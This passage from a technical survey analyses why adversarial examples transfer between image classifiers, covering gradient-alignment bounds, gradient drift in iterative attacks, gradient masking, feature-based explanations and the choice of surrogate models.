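The proof bounds the probability of each way transfer can fail. Either model may be wrong on the clean image, or the attack may fail against the surrogate or against the target. The first three probabilities are at most η̂, η and α, which leaves only the last to bound. Two gradients with a cosine of R, scaled to length 1, are √(2 − 2R) apart, so progress along one can exceed progress along the other by at most ε√(2 − 2R). If the attack makes enough progress on the surrogate, it must therefore make almost as much on the target. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average,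 then gives a bound on the probability that the attack fails against the target.

This step is very loose. At a cosine of 0.9, the proof allows for a loss of progress of 0.45ε, but an attacker who moves straight along the surrogate's gradient loses only 0.1ε. At a cosine of 0.5, the proof allows for a loss of ε, the entire budget. So if c is positive, as it is whenever the target is confidently right about at least one image, the lower bound can be above zero only when R_min is greater than 0.5.

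Even a cosine of 1 may not help. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, every successful attack transfers, so R_min is 1 and the square root disappears. But ĉ comes from the easiest image and c from the hardest, so ĉ is no larger than c, and the remaining terms add up to zero or less. *TRS* is therefore wrong to describe C as a positive constant in this case. C can be positive only if every image is harder to attack on the surrogate than any image is on the target.

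### An upper bound, and how much it depends on the cosine

The other theorem also assumes that no input gradient of either model is longer than B. The probability of transfer is then at most

(ξ̂ + ξ) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²]

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ̂ and ξ are the empirical risks, which are the two models' average losses on clean data. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for a wrong label on any clean image.

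The square root comes from the angle θ between the two gradients. A perturbation can't point along both, and the best compromise is the direction halfway between them, which has a cosine of cos(θ/2) = √((1 + R)/2) with each. At least one model's loss for the correct label therefore rises by at most εB times this cosine, plus a curvature term. Its loss for the wrong label can fall by up to εB, which gives the 1 in the formula. Such small changes in loss can change that model's label only if its loss on the clean image was already high. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens, because the average loss is low.

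Suppose both empirical risks are 0.05, ℓ_min is 5, B is 3 and β is 2. The table shows the upper bound for perpendicular and for identical gradients.

| Budget ε | Bound if R_max = 0 | Bound if R_max = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.7 | 23% | does not apply |
| 0.8 | does not apply | does not apply |

At a budget of 0.3, the bound is almost the same whether the gradients are identical or perpendicular. Even if the gradients were opposite everywhere, the bound would be 2.6%. The cosine matters only at budgets close to the point where the theorem stops applying.

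The bound is small because these hypothetical models are robust to every attack. With a budget of 0.3, even a white-box attacker can raise the loss for the correct label by at most 0.99 and lower the loss for a wrong label from 5 to no less than 4.01. The predicted label can change only if the clean loss was at least 3.02, 60 times the average.

With ten classes and the cross-entropy loss, the true probability of transfer in this example is zero. Every wrong label has a loss of at least 5 on clean images, so its probability is at most 0.7%. The correct label then has a probability of at least 94% and a loss of at most 0.063, far below 3.02. Real models are usually uncertain about some images, and a single such image can make ℓ_min small enough to turn the denominator negative. The version for targeted attacks is even harder to satisfy if we read it literally, because its minimum covers the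 chosen label's loss on all inputs, including images of the chosen class.

The upper bound can also rise when transfer falls. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) give the surrogate and the target separate values of β and B in this formula. They argue that less smooth targets resist transfer better, even though such targets have a larger β, which raises the bound. Their argument works only if the gradients also become less similar. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the median cosine between the gradients fell from about 0.25 toward zero as they lowered the target's learning rate. At the lowest rate, the target was less smooth and had 48% accuracy under a transfer attack, compared with 0% at the default rate, but its clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. In the example above, lowering R_max from 1 to 0 while raising the target's β from 2 to 10 would increase the bound from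 3.3% to 3.5%.

Measured cosines can't determine R_min and R_max. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports average cosines of 0.024 and 0.032 between surrogates and unseen targets for two attacks. An average of 0.024 is compatible with an R_max of 1, because a single input with parallel gradients is enough, and also with an R_min of −1. Testing more images can only widen the observed range, and no finite test covers all inputs.

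Some later bounds don't use worst-case cosines. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the target's risk using three main quantities: how well the example fools the surrogates, how sharply their loss changes around it, and how much the surrogates and targets differ. The sharpness term depends on the loss near the adversarial example, which the gradient at the original image may describe poorly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) assumes a smooth objective only along the attack's path, but its guarantee covers a single gradient step.

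### Multi-step attacks and drifting gradients

Most strong attacks recompute the surrogate's gradient many times. The change in the target's loss depends only on where the attack starts and ends, so we can add it up along the route the attack took instead of along a straight line. If an ℓ2 attack takes small steps of length s and never has to pull back to stay within its limits, the total is approximately

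Δℓ ≈ s(S₁R₁ + S₂R₂ + … )

where Sⱼ is the size of the target's gradient at step j and Rⱼ is the alignment of the two models' gradients there. This gives a reason for the finding in *The Scissors Effect* that alignment averaged over an attack's ten steps predicts transfer better than alignment at the original image.

The starting gradient is a poor predictor of the perturbation an iterative attack will find. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* compares one-step and iterative perturbations computed on the same standard Inception v3 network. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.13, and the single step reached 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found, so curvature matters a great deal even for an ordinary ImageNet network.

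Alignment also tends to get worse as an attack proceeds. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the iterated fast gradient sign method on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used steps of a hundredth of the budget and measured the cosine between each pair's gradients at each new point. After some initial steps, the gradients became less and less alike.

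They trace the drift to two parts of the gradient calculation. With the cross-entropy loss, the calculation starts at the output with the vector p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. It then passes back through the layers, where each inactive ReLU blocks its part of the signal. Two networks can differ in their probabilities, in which ReLUs are active, or both.

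The attack itself drives the two models' probabilities apart, because it makes the surrogate confidently wrong faster than the target. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. After several steps, the surrogate might give them probabilities of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), and the target (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The vectors p − y are then (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01) and (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.70. The surrogate's next step concentrates on the second class, while the target is more vulnerable to a push toward the third. Li and colleagues suggest that each poorly aligned step may make the next one worse. With two classes, the p − y vectors can't become misaligned in this way, because they always point in the same direction.

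To test the explanation, they replaced either the probabilities or the pattern of active units in the surrogate's gradient calculation with the target's, which a real transfer attacker couldn't do. Either replacement improved transfer considerably. The probabilities seemed to matter more in the early steps, and the active units slightly more at the end. Their attack computes part of the gradient at a less perturbed point. This kept the gradients better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps, and raised the success rate by 4 percentage points by step 100.

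Drift could help explain why iterative attacks, which are stronger against the surrogate, often transfer less well than one-step attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the one-step attack fooled VGG-16 more often than its iterated version did. But the one-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterated attack may move many pixels by less, so part of the gap may come from the one-step attack's larger perturbation. Also, the pairs that Li and colleagues measured shared an architecture, and drift may be faster or slower between networks with different architectures.

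### When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack

In the linear formula, a transfer attack raises the target's loss R times as much as a white-box attack does, and R is at most 1. However, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports transfer attacks that did better than white-box attacks. The experiment used two ImageNet networks whose training included one-step adversarial examples. Each attack took a single step toward the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability, with a budget of 16/256 per pixel. The table gives the error rates on 10,000 images, including any that the networks would have misclassified without an attack.

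| Model used to compute the attack | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Standard Inception v4 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Standard Inception v3 | 35.6% | 30.3% |
| Standard Inception ResNet v2 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| The other adversarially trained network | 35.9% | 25.7% |

Standard networks, as usual, misclassified white-box examples more often than transferred ones. Inception v4, for example, misclassified 60.2% of white-box examples and 31% to 39% of transferred ones. For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the error rate under the attack from Inception v4 was 1.36 times the white-box error rate. This ratio can't be a cosine, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

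The explanation is gradient masking, in which the target's gradient is not a useful guide for finding adversarial examples. One-step adversarial training rewards a network for low loss at the point a single gradient step reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near the training images so that the gradient points in a harmless direction while perturbations in other directions remain dangerous. An attacker can still find those directions using the gradient of a surrogate without this distortion.

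Suppose the target's loss rises along its own gradient at a rate of 2 for a distance of 0.05 and then falls at a rate of 0.2. With a budget of 0.3, the white-box rise predicted by the first-order formula is 0.6, but the actual rise is 0.05. Along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises at a rate of 0.4 for the first 0.05 and then at a rate of 1. The predicted rise is 0.12 and the actual rise is 0.27, so the transfer attack raises the loss more than five times as much as the white-box attack.

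The measurements fit this explanation. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, a single step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, down from 19% in the standard network. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the standard network, so judged by S, the adversarially trained network would have seemed more vulnerable. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moved the attack away from the distorted region and made it much stronger.

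Other kinds of masking make the gradient vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 classifier with extreme scores that Croce and Hein described. S is then close to zero, so the formula predicts that no small perturbation will do damage, but adversarial examples made on a surrogate with an ordinary gradient may still fool the classifier.

An attacker who knows the target can in principle do at least as much damage as any transfer attack within the same budget. If a transfer attack does more, the white-box attack must have missed better perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore treats such a result as a warning sign. Its other warning signs include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and attacks that still fail when the budget is unlimited.

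*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign of failure, a large gap between one-step attacks and other attacks, on the grounds that the gradient at the starting point is then not a useful direction. This must be a matter of degree, because the standard Inception v3 also had a large gap, yet white-box attacks on it still worked much better than any transferred attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the defenses included a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. For these, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense forward but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A transfer attack is similar, because the attacker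 computes a direction on a substitute model and the damage depends on how well that direction works on the real one.

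## Why do separately trained models have aligned gradients?

The first-order formula takes the gradient alignment R as given, so it doesn't explain why R should be positive. The alignment most likely comes from the data, because models trained on the same task learn some of the same patterns. Researchers disagree about what those patterns are, and few of their experiments measured gradients.

### Similar weights on the same task

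Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that networks trained on the same task resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier's gradient points along its weight vector, so two linear classifiers with similar weights have aligned gradients at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues expected similar weights even from different training images, because an algorithm that generalizes should reach roughly the same solution from different samples.

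Accurate models don't always have aligned gradients. Demontis and colleagues trained weakly regularized linear SVMs on different images. The SVMs were accurate, but the cosine between their gradients was only 0.14.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea by comparing the wrong labels that different models gave to the same adversarial examples. They made the examples on a deep network for MNIST, then tested two simpler models on the ones it misclassified. These were a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Among the examples that each simpler model also got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The linear classifier was wrong more often, on about 65% of the examples, compared with 29% for the RBF network.

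The gap between the two models supports the linear explanation. But the RBF network isn't linear, and its 54.3% is far above the 11% expected from random wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the network must have a strong linear component, though they acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that transfer. Another possible explanation is that a distorted 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so any reasonable classifier is more likely to label it a 9.

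*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. If the network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out exact linearity, but neighboring pieces can have similar gradients, and the rise in the loss depends on the average slope along the path.

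Liu and colleagues also challenged the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the networks resemble one linear classifier. However, the cosines between gradients were still well above chance, so the networks shared something. When Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label that all three ResNets gave was "orange", perhaps because many anemone fish are that color.

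### A direction that comes from the data alone

Without training a surrogate, an attacker can sometimes find a direction that fools many models. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images in each of two classes and shifted each image toward the other class's average.

Shifting an input in the direction from its own class's average to the other class's average reduces the margin of almost any accurate linear classifier. If w is the weight vector and δ is half the difference between the two class averages, the average scores of the two classes differ by 2wᵀδ. A classifier with a negative wᵀδ would rank the classes in the wrong order on average, so an accurate one almost always has a positive wᵀδ. The shift needed to fool such a classifier is about half the distance between the class averages.

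For other models, Tramèr and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as a fixed function that turns an image into a list of features, so the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. They prove that, under two conditions, the shift fools the model on at least some inputs.

- In feature space, the last layer's weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages. Their cosine with it, Δ, has to be much larger than the model's error rate.
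- Shifting the image moves its features in roughly that direction too. On average, they have to move toward the other class by at least half the distance between the class averages, plus an extra amount to compensate for any sideways movement.

The proof understates the extra movement needed. It assumes that the weights' cosine with any sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ, but by Pythagoras's theorem it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). If Δ is 0.51, each unit of sideways movement requires 1.69 units of extra movement, not 0.96. Some models that seem to meet the second condition may therefore fail it.

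Tramèr and colleagues tested the shift on handwritten 3s and 7s, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Meets the second condition, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

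Guessing would give about 50%, so the shift left three of the models no better than chance. The convolutional network had the highest Δ but was the hardest to fool, because shifting the image didn't move its features far enough in the right direction. Similar shifts also worked on Android malware, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

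This explains why accurate models can share a weakness, but a shared weakness doesn't guarantee aligned gradients. Suppose the weight vectors of two linear models each have a cosine of 0.55 with δ. If their components orthogonal to δ are unrelated, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.3, but it could be as low as −0.4 if those components point in opposite directions.

### Accurate models that rely on different features

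Tramèr and colleagues also used an altered version of the same 3s and 7s to refute a more pessimistic hypothesis, that attacks will transfer between any two models that are accurate on a task and vulnerable to adversarial examples.

A linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate on the original images of 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels near the center of every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this XOR pattern because neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model can compute the product of the two pixels, which is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7.

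After both models were retrained on the altered images, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, while changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, and fooling both models required combining the attacks.

The earlier conditions help explain the failure. Shifting an image toward the other class's average barely changes the two special pixels, so it hardly changes the product that the quadratic model depends on. The two models' gradients were probably also close to perpendicular, since the quadratic model's gradient would be concentrated on two pixels that the linear model does not use.

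So two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without attacks transferring between them. For attacks to transfer, the models also have to rely on some of the same patterns. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset produces accurate, vulnerable models that share no such patterns.

### Theorems about shared directions

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that moving an image in certain directions can fool whole families of classifiers. Their first result covers all linear classifiers that label every image in a training set correctly. One of these is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training images. Let w* be its weight vector, and let the two classes be +1 and −1. Moving a training image far enough against w* if its class is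 +1, or along w* if its class is −1, makes every classifier in the family misclassify it.

The proof uses the fact that w* is a weighted sum of the training images, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the αᵢ are never negative, the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier in the family, with weights w and bias b,

wᵀw* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)

The classifier is right about every image, so no term in this sum is negative and w has a positive cosine with w*.

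The same equation gives a lower bound on the cosine. If a classifier's boundary is at distance γ from the nearest training image, and the maximum-margin boundary is at distance γ*, the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. Two classifiers that both reach 90% of the maximum distance therefore have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other. If they reach only 70%, the argument no longer guarantees a positive cosine. Stronger regularization favors boundaries further from the data, so this is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' finding that strongly regularized SVMs are much better aligned.

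Another theorem covers linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n images from the same source. With high probability, there is a direction that fools both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2K√n − 4√(n ln n)

images from each sample. Here ρ is the largest share of its own training images that either classifier gets wrong or only barely right, and K is the largest possible length of the weights times the largest length of an image. With 10,000 images, a ρ of 5% and a K of 10, the shared direction works on at least 5,786 images from each sample.

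Charles and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks with two classes and no negative weights in the output layer. The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If the network labels the training set correctly, moving any −1 input far enough in the direction from any −1 training image to any +1 training image takes it out of the region. Otherwise, the region would continue forever in that direction from one of its points. Because the region is convex, it would then do so from all of its points, including the −1 training image, and would contain the +1 image.

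The same direction also fools linear classifiers, because their regions are convex too. The reverse doesn't always hold. Charles and colleagues constructed a dataset where moving images of class −1 along w* fails to fool a ReLU network. They found a similar asymmetry on MNIST when they trained 50 SVMs and 50 larger neural networks, each on 10,000 random images. Adversarial examples made on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, but examples made on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. They suggest that attacks transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries. As with the ImageNet networks, gradient alignment at the original image can't explain the asymmetry, but differences in the white-box budget or in curvature could.

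These theorems don't limit the size of the perturbation. Moving an image far enough toward another class may change what it shows, and then the new label isn't a mistake. The theorems show only that a shared direction exists, not that an attack using the surrogate's gradient will find it.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the shared patterns are real properties of the data that people don't notice. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation with a small change to the image. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats could be such a feature. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't discourage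 a model from using the texture. If two models both learn it, the same small change raises both losses, and their gradients share a component.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image until a standard network gave it that label, and then replaced the correct label with the wrong one. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. When they had chosen the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave all the images of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify ordinary images, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have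 contained patterns that help classify ordinary images.

To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on images perturbed and relabeled with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's attacks when trained normally. This fits the theory, but the experiment didn't measure gradients, and it found a correlation across only five architectures. An architecture could score high on both measures because it resembles a ResNet-50 in some other way.

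Ilyas and colleagues discuss two early replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that didn't transfer, and a network trained on them couldn't classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one model, although the result also supports the link between transfer and shared features. Gabriel Goh showed that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version of the experiment. This objection doesn't apply to the harder version, in which the robust features point to the wrong label.

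*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this relationship to make targeted attacks that transfer well. If the argument is right, models may share non-robust features partly because they share robust ones.

### Features that share space inside a network

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. The features interfere with one another as a result. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. Raising the second feature by 0.4 then lowers the network's reading of the first by 0.2, even though the first hasn't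 changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied adversarial attacks on small linear networks. Each input value was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the label after every attack. The networks had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than classes. An attacker could then make a network choose the wrong class by slightly changing the evidence for many classes, including ones unrelated to the decision.

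An iterative attack found perturbations that had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the arrangement of the features. Some of this agreement is expected, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the margin in a linear network, and the attack also follows a gradient. The transfer rates are more informative. They rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different networks became more alike. The arrangement determines the gradients in these networks, so changing how alike the arrangements are comes close to varying gradient alignment directly.

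In the superposition account, models trained on similar data have aligned gradients because correlations in the data influence how the models arrange features. The shared patterns don't have to be useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, since two networks could share a side effect of compression. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and they also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes, from experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

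### Evidence from transfer alone

Few of these studies measured alignment. Liu and colleagues computed cosines between gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues computed the cosine between each model's final weights and the difference in class averages. The other experiments on real images mostly compared labels, accuracies or transfer rates. Two studies from 2026 also do this, so they can show which models are vulnerable to the same attacks but not whether gradient alignment is the reason.

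Mamede and colleagues built their 60 deepfake detectors from every combination of six backbones (network architectures), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They could then compare pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that didn't, while keeping the other main properties of both detectors fixed. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and another attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

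| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack averaged over transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same architecture family, different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Most pairs in the pretraining comparison had different backbones, so the two models in each couldn't have started from the same weights. For those pairs, the benefit must have come from the pretraining data or task, which supports the idea that models inherit shared features from data.

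The ranking also depends on the attack, so a single measure of similarity between two models can't fully predict transfer. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone produces similar local sensitivities, while shared data leads models to learn similar fragile cues. Averaging over transformations may cancel the sensitivities that depend on exact pixel positions, which would make the backbone matter less. But the second attack is also designed to fool the surrogate with some confidence, so averaging may not be the only reason the backbone matters less. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once and didn't measure gradients or internal representations.

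In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer from a neural network to classifiers that use hand-designed features. The features were histograms of oriented gradients, which count the directions of edges in small blocks of an image. "Gradients" here means changes in brightness across the image, not derivatives of a loss. They made the adversarial examples on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. A one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. The one-step attack reduced accuracy more than the iterative attack in every comparison.

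They conclude that hand-designed features give no inherent protection, but they tested the classifiers on perturbed versions of their training images. The table compares those results with cross-validation accuracy on clean, unseen images for one setting of the features.

| Classifier | Clean images, unseen | Clean images, used in training | Same training images after the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
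| Nearest neighbors | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| SVM with a kernel | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |

The first three classifiers had partly memorized their training images. After the attack, their accuracy was close to their accuracy on new images. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the images no longer matching the memorized ones. The linear SVM is better evidence, because it had hardly memorized anything and still lost about a third of its accuracy. But Hsain and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size, so even that drop may have little to do with the direction of VGG-16's gradient.

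## Which surrogate models give attacks that transfer well?

An attacker can choose the surrogate but can't change the target. In the first-order formula, the size of the surrogate's gradient cancels, so only its direction affects the result. If models trained on the same task rely on some of the same patterns, part of the surrogate's gradient reflects those patterns and helps the attack. The rest is specific to the surrogate and wastes some of the perturbation budget.

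### The shared and private parts of a gradient

We can again split each gradient into a shared part and a perpendicular private part, as we did for the SVMs trained on different images. If the shared part makes up a fraction a of the squared length of the surrogate's gradient and a fraction b of the squared length of the target's, then

R = √(ab)

The attacker can't control b, but can raise a by averaging the gradients of several surrogates. Averaging keeps the shared part and partly cancels the private parts. With n independent surrogates whose private parts are equally long, the squared length of the private part falls to 1/n of its original value, and the shared fraction becomes na/(1 + (n − 1)a).

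The table assumes that a and b are both 4%, which gives a single surrogate a cosine of 0.04. This is the highest average cosine that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. The last column is for a linear target.

| Surrogates averaged | Shared fraction of their average gradient | R | Budget needed, relative to white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 4 | 14% | 0.08 | 13 times |
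| 16 | 40% | 0.13 | 8 times |
| 100 | 81% | 0.18 | 5.6 times |
| No limit | 100% | 0.20 | 5 times |

R can't exceed √b, because no surrogate contains the target's private part.

A single surrogate with little private noise can match the average of many noisy ones. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the shared fraction was about 14% for weakly regularized linear SVMs and 88% for strongly regularized ones. By the formula above, an attacker would have to average about 45 of the weakly regularized SVMs to match one strongly regularized SVM.

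Real surrogates are rarely independent. Those with the same architecture may share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging doesn't remove them. Gradient size also matters in an average, because a surrogate whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' will dominate the direction, even if it is the worst aligned with the target.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Training the surrogate differently can change the private part. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets, where a budget of zero means ordinary training. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, aiming each at a randomly chosen wrong label and allowing changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The table shows the share of all 1,000 adversarial examples that each target classified as the chosen label.

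| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The best amount of robustness in a surrogate depends on the target. Success against every convolutional target peaked when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1. The two transformers in the table were easier to fool with attacks from the more robust surrogate. Against targets that had undergone strong adversarial training, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

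Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, although no single ordinary network overlaps much with all the others. As the training budget grows, the surrogate gradually stops using fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it no longer change those features. In the decomposition, a little adversarial training would mostly remove parts private to the surrogate, and a lot would remove shared ones too. This fits the table, but the evidence concerns how well attacks transfer a network's internal features, not the cosine between gradients.

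### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between the surrogate's gradient similarity, which is R averaged over the data, and its smoothness. They measure smoothness by the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, averaged over the data. A lower value means a smoother model.

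Their theorem adapts the lower bound on transfer from *TRS*, replacing the smoothness constant β with the highest curvature at any input in the data distribution. The bound rises with the worst-case cosine and falls as the surrogate becomes more curved. It is better read as motivation than as a guarantee. Like the original, it is uninformative unless the worst-case cosine is above 0.5, and the average cosine between two ordinary networks in their CIFAR-10 measurements was 0.141. Replacing β this way also leaves a gap in the proof, because the error of a first-order estimate depends on the curvature along the whole path to the adversarial example, not just at the clean image.

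The argument that adversarial training smooths a model is more convincing. Adversarial training minimizes the ordinary loss plus the largest rise in loss that a perturbation within the training budget can cause. If a training image is at a minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the largest rise is about half the curvature times the square of the budget. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the penalty on curvature.

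The surrogates were ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 models fine-tuned on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds for each setting. As the training budget grew, curvature fell steeply at first and then leveled off, while the cosine similarity between surrogate and ordinary target gradients fell gradually throughout. Transfer would then rise while the surrogate is rapidly getting smoother, and fall once curvature levels off and similarity keeps declining.

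Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial training reduces a surrogate's similarity to the target because adversarial examples lie away from the ordinary data, so a model trained on them has in effect learned from a different distribution. They tested this with data augmentation, which also changes the training distribution. Cutout, which hides part of each image, lowered the average cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.103. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, lowered it to 0.047. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and Cutmix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, lowered it to about 0.035.

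Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother, but attacks made on them transferred less well. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, even the mildest smoothing cut the success rate against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 44.8%. Attacks made on augmented surrogates also transferred poorly, even when the surrogates were highly accurate. Strong Mixup raised the surrogate's test accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1% but lowered its success rate to 27.6%.

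### Smoother surrogates without a change of data

If this explanation is right, training that smooths a model without changing the data should avoid the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, of the scores with respect to the input (the Jacobian), and of the loss with respect to the weights. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 surrogates and an ordinary VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10.

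| Training of the surrogate | Cosine with the target | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Weight gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5% | 87.1% |
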